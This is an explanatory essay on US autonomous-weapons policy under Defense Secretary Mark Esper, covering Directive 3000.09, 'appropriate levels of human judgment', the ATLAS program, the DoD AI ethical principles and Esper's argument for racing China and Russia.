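# Mark Esper on autonomous weapons and human judgment over the use of force

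## What did US policy on autonomous weapons require while Esper was in office?

Mark Esper served under President Donald Trump as Secretary of the Army from 2017 to 2019 and as Secretary of Defense from July 2019 to November 2020. When he took charge of the Department of Defense, it already had a written policy on autonomous weapons, which are weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

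While Esper was in office, US policy on autonomous weapons was Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012. The Pentagon amended it in May 2017 only to update office titles and references, so its substance still dated from the Obama administration.

The policy assigned responsibilities and set guidelines to make failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement" rarer and less harmful. The Pentagon uses this term for force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US white paper for the United Nations expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva, adds that even an attack on an authorized target could count as unintended if, say, the two sides had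 negotiated a ceasefire since the authorization.

### Who selects the target

The directive classified weapons by whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Selecting meant deciding to attack a particular target or a specific group of targets. Finding, tracking and identifying possible targets did not count as selecting, and a machine could do all three in any class of weapon.

The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, could "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This category included "human-supervised" weapons, which were designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage became unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system was one meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator had selected.

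Many people describe the same classes in terms of a loop. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing updated just after Esper left office, labels semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised ones "human on the loop" and fully autonomous ones "human out of the loop". The directive did not use the phrase "human in the loop". According to the primer, the directive's classes depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous missile can be much more advanced than an autonomous one.

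The directive did not cover systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. The exclusion of mines is surprising, since a mine goes off when anyone or anything triggers it, and nobody chooses the victim.

### Testing and the senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope had to undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials. The trials had to show that the weapon worked as expected against an adaptive enemy. The weapon also had to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or, if it could not, break off or request instructions from a human operator. It had to be robust enough to minimize failures and seizure by outsiders.

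Testers were to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings. If engineers changed the system after its first operational tests, they had to retest the software to confirm that the safety features still worked, and test each new operating state. The Congressional Research Service notes that this requirement covers changes made by machine learning, which would make it difficult to certify a weapon that keeps learning in the field. The controls had to be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

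Some weapons also had to pass a senior review, in which three officials had to approve the weapon before formal development began and again before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, recalls in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Pentagon split the acquisition office in two in 2018. By the end of Esper's term, according to the Congressional Research Service, the head of either successor office could give the acquisition approval. The Department of Defense did not require the secretary's signature at either stage.

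For the first approval, the three officials had to confirm that the design allowed for human judgment and guarded against failure and tampering, that test plans existed, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review. The second approval required completed tests, working safeguards, training and doctrine in place, and a finished legal review.

Three uses escaped the senior review and went through the ordinary process for approving weapons:

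1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. If such a weapon was part of an unmanned platform, its designers had to make sure that it would not start choosing its own targets when communications failed.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defended a manned base, or a manned platform such as a ship, against attacks that came very fast or in overwhelming numbers. These could not select people as targets.
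3. Autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Any weapon outside these exemptions needed the three signatures. The policy therefore did not forbid a supervised gun that selected people as targets, or a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. A field commander also could not avoid the review by modifying or using an exempt weapon in a way that no longer fitted the exemption.

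In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all of the review's requirements except the legal review. Scharre describes this as effectively "an escape clause from the approval process".

It seems that nobody used the review while Esper was in office, so it is hard to judge how it worked in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The Congressional Research Service reported the same in December 2020 and said this was because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. That may well be right, but Scharre describes another weakness in the old text, which did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. Nothing in the acquisition process forced a program office to raise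 the question either, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence that no weapon ever met the criteria.

### A missile and a loitering munition

The 2018 white paper cites the Javelin, an anti-tank missile, as an example of autonomy already in common use. A soldier decides to destroy a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the tank. The Department of Defense included such "fire and forget" weapons in its definition of semi-autonomous systems because a person chose the target and the missile only had to reach it. A Javelin needed testing, a legal review and ordinary approval, but no senior review.

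The definition also covered missiles that lock on only after launch. The seeker on such a missile turns on in flight, when something other than the intended target may be in its view. The directive still counted the missile as semi-autonomous if the procedures for firing it made it as likely as possible that the seeker would find only targets an operator had selected. The missile's exemption therefore depended partly on the procedures its crew followed.

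A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. Whoever launches it knows what kind of target it will attack and roughly where, but does not choose the specific radar.

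An American equivalent would not have qualified for any of the exemptions, because no operator selects the individual target, the weapon attacks instead of defending a base or a ship, and it destroys what it hits. An override button would have made it an operator-supervised weapon, but the exemption for supervised weapons covered only local defense. The weapon would have needed all three signatures before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

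A weapon can loiter without belonging to this class. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, and the munition took over only to pursue a target they had selected.

The 2012 text, which still applied under Esper, allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator had selected, but it never defined the term. If "the enemy radars in this valley" counted as a specific target group, a program office might have presented something very like a Harpy as semi-autonomous and skipped the senior review. Scharre writes that the term caused "considerable confusion". The Pentagon did not specify until 2023 that a general class or type of target does not qualify.

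### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers had to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the approvals, so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 reissue kept this phrase.

The standard was a design requirement about what the weapon had to make possible for the people using it. A separate clause on conduct required anyone who authorized, directed or operated such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

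Neither clause banned autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service had to correct "a number of news reports" that said otherwise. Neither required a person to approve each shot. The Research Service reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who understands how an autonomous weapon behaves and sends it to a particular place at a particular time for a particular purpose could meet the standard even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

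The government declined to fix a level of human judgment that counts as "appropriate". The 2018 white paper, quoted by the Research Service, calls the word "a flexible term" because no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

The United States argued in the white paper that less human involvement is sometimes better. Its examples were Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, defensive systems that can strike incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It expected more such cases as the technology improved. On that view, the amount of human involvement the standard requires could shrink over the years without any change to its text.

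The white paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little judgment, "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever strikes the machine recommends. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The first point is stronger, because it shows that human approval of every strike can be a formality. The aircraft example is less convincing, since no pilot in that position wants to hit the ground and the intention is easy to infer. A weapon choosing among possible targets may have to match much subtler intentions.

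According to the white paper, the directive's wording reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions". People can set limits in advance, for instance by confining a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters or by having it react only to signals that civilian objects do not normally give off.

The government took the same position while Esper was secretary. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles*, dated 1 September 2020, lists three uses of autonomy that the law of war allows. A weapon may home in on a target someone has chosen, a machine may help a commander decide what to strike, and a weapon may select and attack targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating it. For this last use, the paper requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that users take feasible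 precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or giving it a self-destruct mechanism.

Many other governments and campaigners wanted a different standard, "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban, called in a statement to the Geneva talks for such control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack", and for a prohibition on weapons that operate without it. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), at least three-quarters of states in the discussion were treating human control as central by September 2020. But the American delegation argued in its statement on *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that the law of war contains no requirement for "human control" as such, only duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions.

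The Harpy, which chooses for itself which radar to destroy, would face very different rules under the two standards. It would be unlawful under the campaign's version unless a person controlled each attack. The directive required three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding.

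## What did Esper say about human judgment over force?

In June 2018 and November 2019, Esper described a weapon that fires only when a person decides it should, which was stricter than what the directive he administered required. Both remarks were answers to questions, and neither was an order or a rule. In a prepared speech in September 2020, he used looser wording.

### A soldier in the loop

As Army secretary, Esper talked about autonomy mainly as a way to keep soldiers out of danger. In May 2018 he told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, about riding in a truck that drove itself behind a manned one. He said convoys like that could have spared soldiers from roadside bombs in Iraq. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Secretary Rides Robot Truck* (2018), he also called autonomy "certainly critical" to the vehicles that would replace the Army's Bradley troop carriers and eventually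 its Abrams tanks. His examples were driving across rough ground and keeping formation, and he did not discuss who would fire the guns.

That question came up on 5 June 2018 at the Brookings Institution, another think tank. Esper said he hoped to start fielding "autonomous, certainly semi-autonomous vehicles that can fight on the battlefield" by 2028. The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, brought up the *Terminator* films and asked how the Pentagon could keep AI from going out of control. Esper replied that in his vision "there will be a soldier in the loop. There needs to be," according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *A Discussion on Priorities for the U.S. Army with Secretary Mark Esper* (2018).

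Esper's model was the Predator, a drone that a crew flies from a distance. He wanted a ground vehicle that could get close to the enemy while a soldier at a screen drove it and fired its gun. He added that a tank with nobody inside would need less armor, so it could be lighter, cheaper and easier to ship. The soldier would have far more control than the directive required. The word "autonomous" overstates the vehicle's independence, since it would be a remote-controlled weapon with some self-driving ability.

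Esper gave a practical reason for keeping the soldier: "The battlefield is too complex". That reason gets weaker as software gets better at handling complexity, unlike the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Esper did not say what he would want once software had improved.

Esper returned to Brookings on 30 April 2019 with bigger plans for the machines. The Army wanted to be able to go "semi-autonomous if not fully autonomous with all of our vehicles", he said in the Brookings Institution's *Is the Army Ready for Great Power Competition?* (2019). He imagined an autonomous tank force that could "fix the enemy" while crewed units maneuvered. Fixing an enemy means holding them in place, normally by shooting at them, so these tanks would probably have to fire. Esper did not mention keeping a soldier in the loop or say who would decide when the tanks fired.

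He may have meant only that the tanks would drive themselves, with a remote gunner still doing the shooting. The remark is too vague to show that he had changed the position he took in 2018. But he did talk about autonomous tanks in combat without separating the driving from the shooting, the distinction the directive depends on.

### The ATLAS notice

Esper's Army had run into trouble over that distinction a few weeks earlier. In early 2019 it published a notice to industry about ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which was meant to let combat vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz reported on it under a headline about "AI-Powered Killing Machines".

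The Army quickly began rewriting the notice to stress that ATLAS would follow Pentagon policy, and the amended version cited Directive 3000.09. An Army official told Defense One that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" the changes (*US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, 2019). Another said the system's abilities did not mean "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody".

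There is no good reason to attribute the amendment to Esper. He was Army secretary at the time, but Defense One names none of the officials it quotes on the notice, and the suggestion came from the office above his. At Brookings that April, he discussed future tanks at some length but did not mention ATLAS. Sydney Freedberg, a Breaking Defense reporter who had covered the affair, asked him a question that morning, but it was about how soon the Army would drop failing programs.

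Citing the directive was also a weaker assurance than many people supposed. Freedberg (2019), in *Fear & Loathing In AI*, quotes Paul Scharre as saying that the Pentagon's policy "doesn't say that the DoD has to keep the human in the loop". Later that month, DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019), a news item on a Pentagon information center's website, said that humans would always have the final decision on lethal action, the misconception Scharre had complained of.

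ATLAS kept a human gunner because it was designed that way. Breaking Defense (2020) pointed out that the Army could have made the system even faster by letting the AI fire, but predicted that this would not happen without a change in US policy. That prediction is too strong given the directive's text, since a self-firing tank could have gone to the senior review.

That June, another Army official, Bruce Jette, told Breaking Defense (2019) that the service might explore less hands-on control. For example, an officer could study live drone images and then authorize several robots to attack multiple targets at once. The robots would need an automated trigger, which ATLAS lacked. Breaking Defense judged that even this would probably comply with Pentagon policy.

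In 2018, Esper described a soldier aiming and firing a gun through a screen. Jette's example was an officer who approves a group of targets and leaves the shooting to the robots. These examples, given within about a year of each other, involve quite different amounts of human control, and the directive allowed both.

### The tank example

Esper's nomination as secretary of defense in July 2019 gave senators a chance to question him about human judgment over force, but his answers revealed little. His written answers on science and technology in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Mark T. Esper* list autonomy as a key technology and emphasize testing, but do not discuss autonomous weapons. The committee also asked what he would consider before recommending military force. He named the threat, the non-military alternatives, the objective and the likely costs,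 among other things. These considerations concern whether to use force at all and do not determine who or what selects each target once fighting starts.

Esper came closest to discussing human judgment over force on 5 November 2019, at a public conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI. Katharina McFarland, a commission member, asked him how AI would change what the Pentagon faced. The exchange is in the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

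Esper first described how tank crews now look out over the battlefield and call out enemy vehicles, with some help from sensors. He then asked the audience to imagine an AI connected to all those sensors and constantly scanning the horizon. Within milliseconds, it would distinguish a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle and a tank from a fighting vehicle. It would also identify which turrets pointed at the crew and which vehicle was the most immediate threat. It "could slew your gun", meaning swing it onto the target. The "man in the loop" would then decide "whether you pull the trigger or not."

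Esper did not name ATLAS, though his example is very similar. Such a tank would count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person would decide whether to attack. The example is stricter than the directive, which did not rule out a tank that fires by itself.

Esper was still only giving an example. As a rule for every weapon, it would forbid defensive systems such as Phalanx from firing automatically at incoming missiles, and nothing in the speech suggests that he wanted that. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics*, a report on the same speech, uses stronger language than Esper did, contrasting Chinese drones with "the kind of human oversight the US military insists on". That phrase is the reporter's and does not appear in the transcript.

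Once the machine has sorted the targets, the value of the crew member's decision depends largely on how often the machine is wrong, which depends on where the tank is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software recognizes every enemy vehicle but also mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for one. On a road with ten enemy vehicles and 990 civilian trucks, it would flag about twenty targets, half of them civilian. A gunner who checked each one carefully would save many lives. In a desert with 990 enemy vehicles and ten civilian trucks, the same software would almost never flag a truck, so the gunner would have almost nothing to correct. A crew that trained mostly in the desert might then trust the machine too much on the road.

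Looking carefully also takes time, and the system is meant to save time. ATLAS's slogan was "time is a weapon", and according to Breaking Defense, historical data show that whoever spots the enemy and fires first usually survives a tank battle. A trained crew could already complete the whole firing sequence in seconds. If the machine saves two of those seconds and the gunner spends them checking its output, the advantage is gone. In a real fight, the gunner would be under strong pressure to fire at whatever the gun was already pointing at. The government's 2018 white paper warned about this kind of reflexive button-pressing.

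Another limit is that a gunner can only approve or reject what the machine offers. If the software ranks the wrong vehicle as the main threat, the gun swings toward it, and the crew may not look at the real threat until too late. Defense One raised a related worry that when software draws a red box around a target on a screen, a soldier cannot tell whether the data behind the box were right or where they came from.

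I do not think this makes the decision worthless, because the sorting in Esper's example settles only part of what matters.

The software identifies a vehicle and where its turret points, but not whether the tank is parked beside an apartment block, whether its crew is climbing out to surrender, or whether a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. A person with a clear view and a few seconds can weigh these things. Esper said AI should be "enabling quicker, faster decisions", but he did not say how much time or information the crew member would have, so it is unclear whether the human decision would be a real check or a formality.

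### The AI ethical principles

The Defense Innovation Board had proposed its five principles for military AI on 31 October 2019, less than a week before the conference. When McFarland asked about them, Esper said he was "very pleased" and that the board had reaffirmed principles the Pentagon already applied to other systems. He added, "This is one we cannot afford to get wrong."

On 24 February 2020, Esper's department adopted principles under the board's five headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It changed some of the board's wording, including the parts on judgment, responsibility and switching systems off.

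For the "responsible" principle, the board had proposed that human beings "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. In the adopted text, Defense Department personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" while remaining responsible for development, deployment and use. "Will" is firmer than "should", and the duty of care is new, but the Pentagon dropped "outcomes". A system can kill the wrong people even if the person who deployed it took care, and the board's wording made it harder to argue that responsibility ends with the decision to use it. The practical difference may be small, since the law of war applies under either version.

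The board's version of the "governable" principle called for "human or automated" ways to disengage or deactivate a system that showed unintended escalatory or other behavior. The adopted text calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, but it doesn't mention escalation or specify whether a person or the machine does this. An automatic cutoff could satisfy either version, so neither guarantees a human off switch.

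"Appropriate levels of judgment" is very close to the directive's standard but omits "human" and "over the use of force". The principles cover all military AI, from software that predicts when a truck will need repairs to systems much closer to the use of force. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, notes that the Pentagon's 2021 budget request included $800 million for its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and for Project Maven, which uses algorithms to find possible military targets in large amounts of video.

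Esper's department therefore adopted a policy that included the directive's language in altered form, but this doesn't justify attributing the directive's own phrase to him. He did not use the phrase or cite the directive in his November 2019 appearance or in his other main speech on AI, in September 2020.

In that second speech, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he told a Defense Department audience that the principles rested on "core values such as transparency, reliability, and governability". He left out responsibility, the heading that deals with human judgment, though "such as" means the list was not complete. To put the principles into practice, he said, the Pentagon had formed a Responsible AI Committee, started a nine-week course for people who build and deliver AI, and was about to train more than 80 acquisition staff in a six-week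 pilot. These measures could change how people design and buy systems, but none gives anyone new power to stop a weapon.

### The simulated dogfight

Esper gave the September speech on 9 September 2020. A few weeks earlier, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had matched an AI system against an experienced Air Force pilot in simulated F-16s. The AI won all five rounds. Esper called this a "resounding victory" and said that a real-world competition with full-scale aircraft would follow in 2024.

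He then added, as reassurance, that "AI's role in our lethality is to support human decision-makers, not replace them." He said AI would free people for more important work and help them reach "the decision point" faster than the competition. The examples he gave next, automated chemistry and better use of the radio spectrum, don't involve choosing a target.

Esper's reassurance is hard to reconcile with the simulated dogfight, in which the AI flew the aircraft and took the shots, and so did replace the pilot. It holds only if the human decision-maker is someone further from the fight, such as the commander who sends the aircraft into it. In the tank example, a person decides whether to fire each time. A commander who launches an AI fighter and lets it choose when to shoot might satisfy the September statement, but not the November one.

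It is hard to know whether Esper's view had changed. The tank example was an improvised answer, while the later line came from a prepared text, which many people usually work on. But the looser wording was closer to the official policy that the US commentaries for the Geneva talks had set out eight days earlier.

The live test took place earlier than planned, in September 2023, when AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA and the Air Force announced the test in April 2024. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take the controls, but did not need to during the dogfights. Officials did not say which side won.

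## Why did Esper say the United States had to stay ahead of China and Russia?

Esper gave human judgment only a few lines in his speeches of November 2019 and September 2020. Most of what he said about AI concerned China and Russia. He did not set his argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. The first country to harness AI will have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years".
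2. China and Russia are pursuing military AI without ethical limits comparable to American ones.
3. Militaries will use AI whatever the United States does.
4. So either authoritarian governments will dominate the battlefield, or the United States, its partners and industry will lead.
5. American companies should therefore help the Pentagon.

In the 2019 speech, Esper said that America's adversaries "are not slowing down" and that the United States must not either. He was asking Congress for "predictable, adequate and timely funding" and complaining about a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government when Congress has not passed a budget. Because he was talking about funding and not about limits on weapons, the remark is no evidence that he wanted looser limits.

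### The lessons he drew from history

Esper fought in the 1991 Gulf War as an infantry officer in the 101st Airborne Division. He recalled that the division moved three brigades more than 350 miles in 96 hours and cut off Iraq's Republican Guard. He said that smart bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS made Iraq's Soviet equipment obsolete, and that rivals then spent more than two decades trying to catch up.

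Esper cited an attack on 11 July 2014 as evidence that they were succeeding. Ukrainian battalions had gathered about five miles from the Russian border when they heard drones overhead. Cyberattacks hit their communications, and then artillery opened fire. Within minutes, Esper said, dozens of soldiers were dead, hundreds more were wounded, and most of the armored vehicles were destroyed. He offered the space race as a model for the American response, in which the United States answered the Soviet Sputnik satellite by creating DARPA and NASA.

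The Gulf War is the best of these examples, though several technologies together produced that advantage. Esper's account of the 2014 attack involves no AI, and Russia was not the first country to have drones or artillery. The attack shows what an army can do by combining existing tools well. The space race counts against the first premise, because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite but still lost the lead. Esper may have noticed the problem, since in the discussion afterwards he told the audience to "set aside Sputnik".

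Esper put the premise more carefully in 2020, when he said that countries that come first "often" gain a decisive advantage. By 2023 he was describing "an ongoing race for dominance" that would last decades, according to Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023). A race that long is still a good reason to keep up, but it gives less reason to fear that whoever gets there first wins for good.

### Did China and Russia lack ethical limits?

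Esper cited President Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leading nation in AI would be "ruler of the world", and Russia's plans for AI-enabled vehicles, aircraft and nuclear submarines. For China, he relied heavily on examples of its surveillance, including its use in repressing the Uyghurs and policing protesters in Hong Kong. These examples show how China treats people under its rule, but not how much autonomy its military gives weapons. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that he warned China had no military ethical guidelines on autonomy or AI in combat, but the transcript of the speech contains no such statement.

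The China specialist Elsa Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found no known Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 and "no clear evidence" that the Chinese military was keener than others to remove people from decisions. She suggested that party leaders who prize central control might be reluctant to hand it to machines.

China did tell the United Nations in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once started, that killed indiscriminately and that kept learning beyond human expectations. As Kania points out, no military seems to want a weapon that its operators cannot stop, so the ban would have restricted China very little. Esper's second premise is therefore fairly well supported as a claim about binding rules, but unproven as a claim about practice.

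According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If so, the contrast Esper drew with China and Russia is weaker now than when he spoke.

### Drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy"

Esper's most specific claim in 2019 was that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. He had just said that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. Defense One's *SecDef* merged the two statements under a headline about "Killer Robots", but Esper did not name a drone or say who was buying the ones advertised as autonomous. In September 2020 he spoke of "autonomous drones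 they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes", which attributes the claim about strikes to the sellers but presents the drones' autonomy as fact.

The 2019 passage closely resembles *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Both mention stealth drones awaiting export and low-cost, long-range autonomous submarines, and quote the same words of President Xi Jinping. Allen was working at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by the time of the speech, which probably drew on his paper. Allen's example of an armed drone with "significant amounts of combat autonomy" was the Blowfish A2, made by the Chinese company Ziyan. Kania also thought Esper may have had a Ziyan product in mind, though FlightGlobal said it was unclear which drone he meant.

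The Blowfish A2 is an armored helicopter drone about 62 centimeters tall. A Ziyan manager said the company could fit it with an AK-47, a machine gun or "whatever the customer wants" (Ehret, 2018, *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*). Ehret reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks. The next year, a company spokesperson said the military version of a newer model, the A3, should be starting deployment with Emirati forces (Genty-Boudry, 2019, *MAKS 2019*). Neither report shows that a Blowfish could choose and attack a target by itself.

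Ziyan said on its website that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. The company gave more detail in *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), a report in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. It said that when an operator presses a button, up to ten drones take off, avoid one another and fly to their "designated target". Once ordered to attack, they coordinate the attack themselves. If a person designates the specific target, the American directive would class this swarm as semi-autonomous, so even if the advertising is accurate, it may not describe a fully autonomous weapon.

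Breaking Defense reported that Esper "clearly stressed" the word "advertised" and inferred that he was at least somewhat skeptical. But its reporter also thought the claim could be true in an alarming way, because it is much easier to program a drone to fire at anything with the size and temperature of a human body than one that can tell a civilian from a fighter. A drone that fires without permission also doesn't need a jam-proof radio link to its operator.

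Later evidence supports the skeptics. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) that the armed drones China has exported so far "are not fully autonomous" but mainly remotely piloted, with some automation in navigation and targeting. His examples are larger aircraft such as the Wing Loong II, so they do not show what a Blowfish can do. As Kania warned, outsiders cannot judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance.

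There is better evidence for Esper's separate claim about Chinese exports to the Middle East. Al-Monitor (2026) lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the region's largest buyers of Chinese drones. It also describes a reported $5 billion deal to build about 48 Wing Loong-3 combat drones a year in Jeddah. Neither government has confirmed the deal.

China's newer systems may come closer to what Ziyan advertised. In March 2026, according to Mako, a state-owned company demonstrated Atlas, a system in which one operator directs up to 96 drones. The developers claim the drones can tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike autonomously. If each of the 96 drones proposed one target, an operator who spent ten seconds checking each target would need 16 minutes. An operator in a hurry would have to approve targets in bulk or leave the choice to the software.

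### If an opponent removes people from the decision

A military could lead in using AI for maintenance, logistics or spotting targets and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Esper did not say that leading required removing human judgment. At the event where he called for America to "get there first", he also gave his example of a tank whose crew decides whether to fire.

Esper stressed the importance of speed, and an opponent might gain it by letting machines decide when to fire. The United States would then have to do the same or find a way to win while deciding more slowly. He did not say in either speech which he would choose.

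In July 2023, Esper spoke on a panel recorded in the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023). He warned against "hard and fast rules" and said that how much human control was needed depended on the weapon and the consequences. For a ship defending itself with the Phalanx gun, he accepted a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. For nuclear decisions, he wanted a person in the loop. The moderator then asked Bonnie Jenkins, a State Department official, about an adversary whose use of AI shortens the time for a decision, and Esper did not address the question.

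In March 2026 he gave a different reason for accepting autonomous weapons. If such a system is less likely to kill civilians than "a 19-year-old young infantryman", he asked, "why not employ that tool?" (Axios, *I don't think it's near an end any time soon*, 2026). This argument depends on the weapon's accuracy, and it leaves open what he would do about a weapon that is faster than a soldier but less accurate.

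In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre discussed where this pressure could lead. Some Chinese scholars write about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre thinks incentives for speed will eventually push people out of the loop, though he expects the shift to take decades.

Pressure to develop autonomous weapons can also come from countries other than authoritarian rivals. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

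Copying a faster opponent may also be a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that an enemy can exploit reliance on autonomy by jamming a system, corrupting its data or feeding it misleading inputs. On that view, the side that removes its people gains speed but becomes easier to fool. The paper also predicts that supervision "on the loop" will turn into rubber-stamping at machine speed, which is a problem for Esper's Aspen answer if anyone extends it far beyond ship defense.

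### Haste, escalation and the idea of a race

Critics of race arguments worry first about haste. Klare noted that Esper announced the AI ethical principles while saying the United States "must accelerate the adoption of AI". Klare wrote that the work of applying the principles had barely begun, while purchases of AI-enabled weapons seemed to be "advancing at top speed". Esper promised "rigorous standards for testing" in 2020, but a year earlier he had called the Pentagon's risk-averse culture the biggest problem with how it bought equipment. Kania and Mako see the same danger in China, where the drive to catch up could lead it to field unsafe or poorly tested weapons.

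The best argument for staying ahead is that a country in the lead has time to test properly, while one that has fallen behind will be tempted not to. But this holds only if the leader uses some of its lead to be careful. Esper said at Aspen that the United States was ahead of China and needed to move "faster and faster". Anja Manuel, on the same panel, also thought the United States was ahead, but concluded that it should use its position to propose limits. Her conclusion fits the argument about testing better than his does.

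The second worry is escalation. Chinese officials told Allen in 2018 that AI might make states more willing to attack, because machines would spare them casualties. They also said that misread signals could start a conflict nobody wanted. Talk of a race can make this worse. Kania writes that American announcements of new defense programs may have led China to redouble its own efforts, and she advises the Pentagon to be careful with its messaging.

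Defenders of Esper's view can answer that American restraint would not stop China. Allen found that most of China's leaders considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, whatever the country's diplomats said about arms races. That supports Esper's third premise but does not establish the fourth, which leaves out the possibility that rivals compete and still agree on some limits. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Involve" could mean that a human approves every strike or only that a human launches the weapon, and each side would struggle to check what the other's software does.

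Some analysts doubt that "arms race" is the right description. Esper did not use that phrase in either speech, but he said "we're in a race" to reach an "end state" before China and Russia. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with two defense analysts, treats AI as a general-purpose technology that affects national power both directly and indirectly. Such a technology has no obvious end point, and much of the benefit goes to whoever uses it well. Esper partly agreed in 2023, when he told Semafor that the United States "does not have an innovation problem" but that the Pentagon struggles to adopt what others invent. If AI development is not a race, being first is a poor measure of success, though a rival's better weapons would be just as dangerous.

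### The appeal to companies

Esper acknowledged at a 2019 conference that some companies had concerns about working on AI with the military. He said American corporations "have a choice in who they work with", unlike those in some other parts of the world. He asked for their help and criticized multinational firms that were "inadvertently or tacitly" supplying technology or research behind China's "unethical use of AI". Defense One reported that Kent Walker, a Google executive, told the same conference that the company had scoped its Chinese operations "very carefully".

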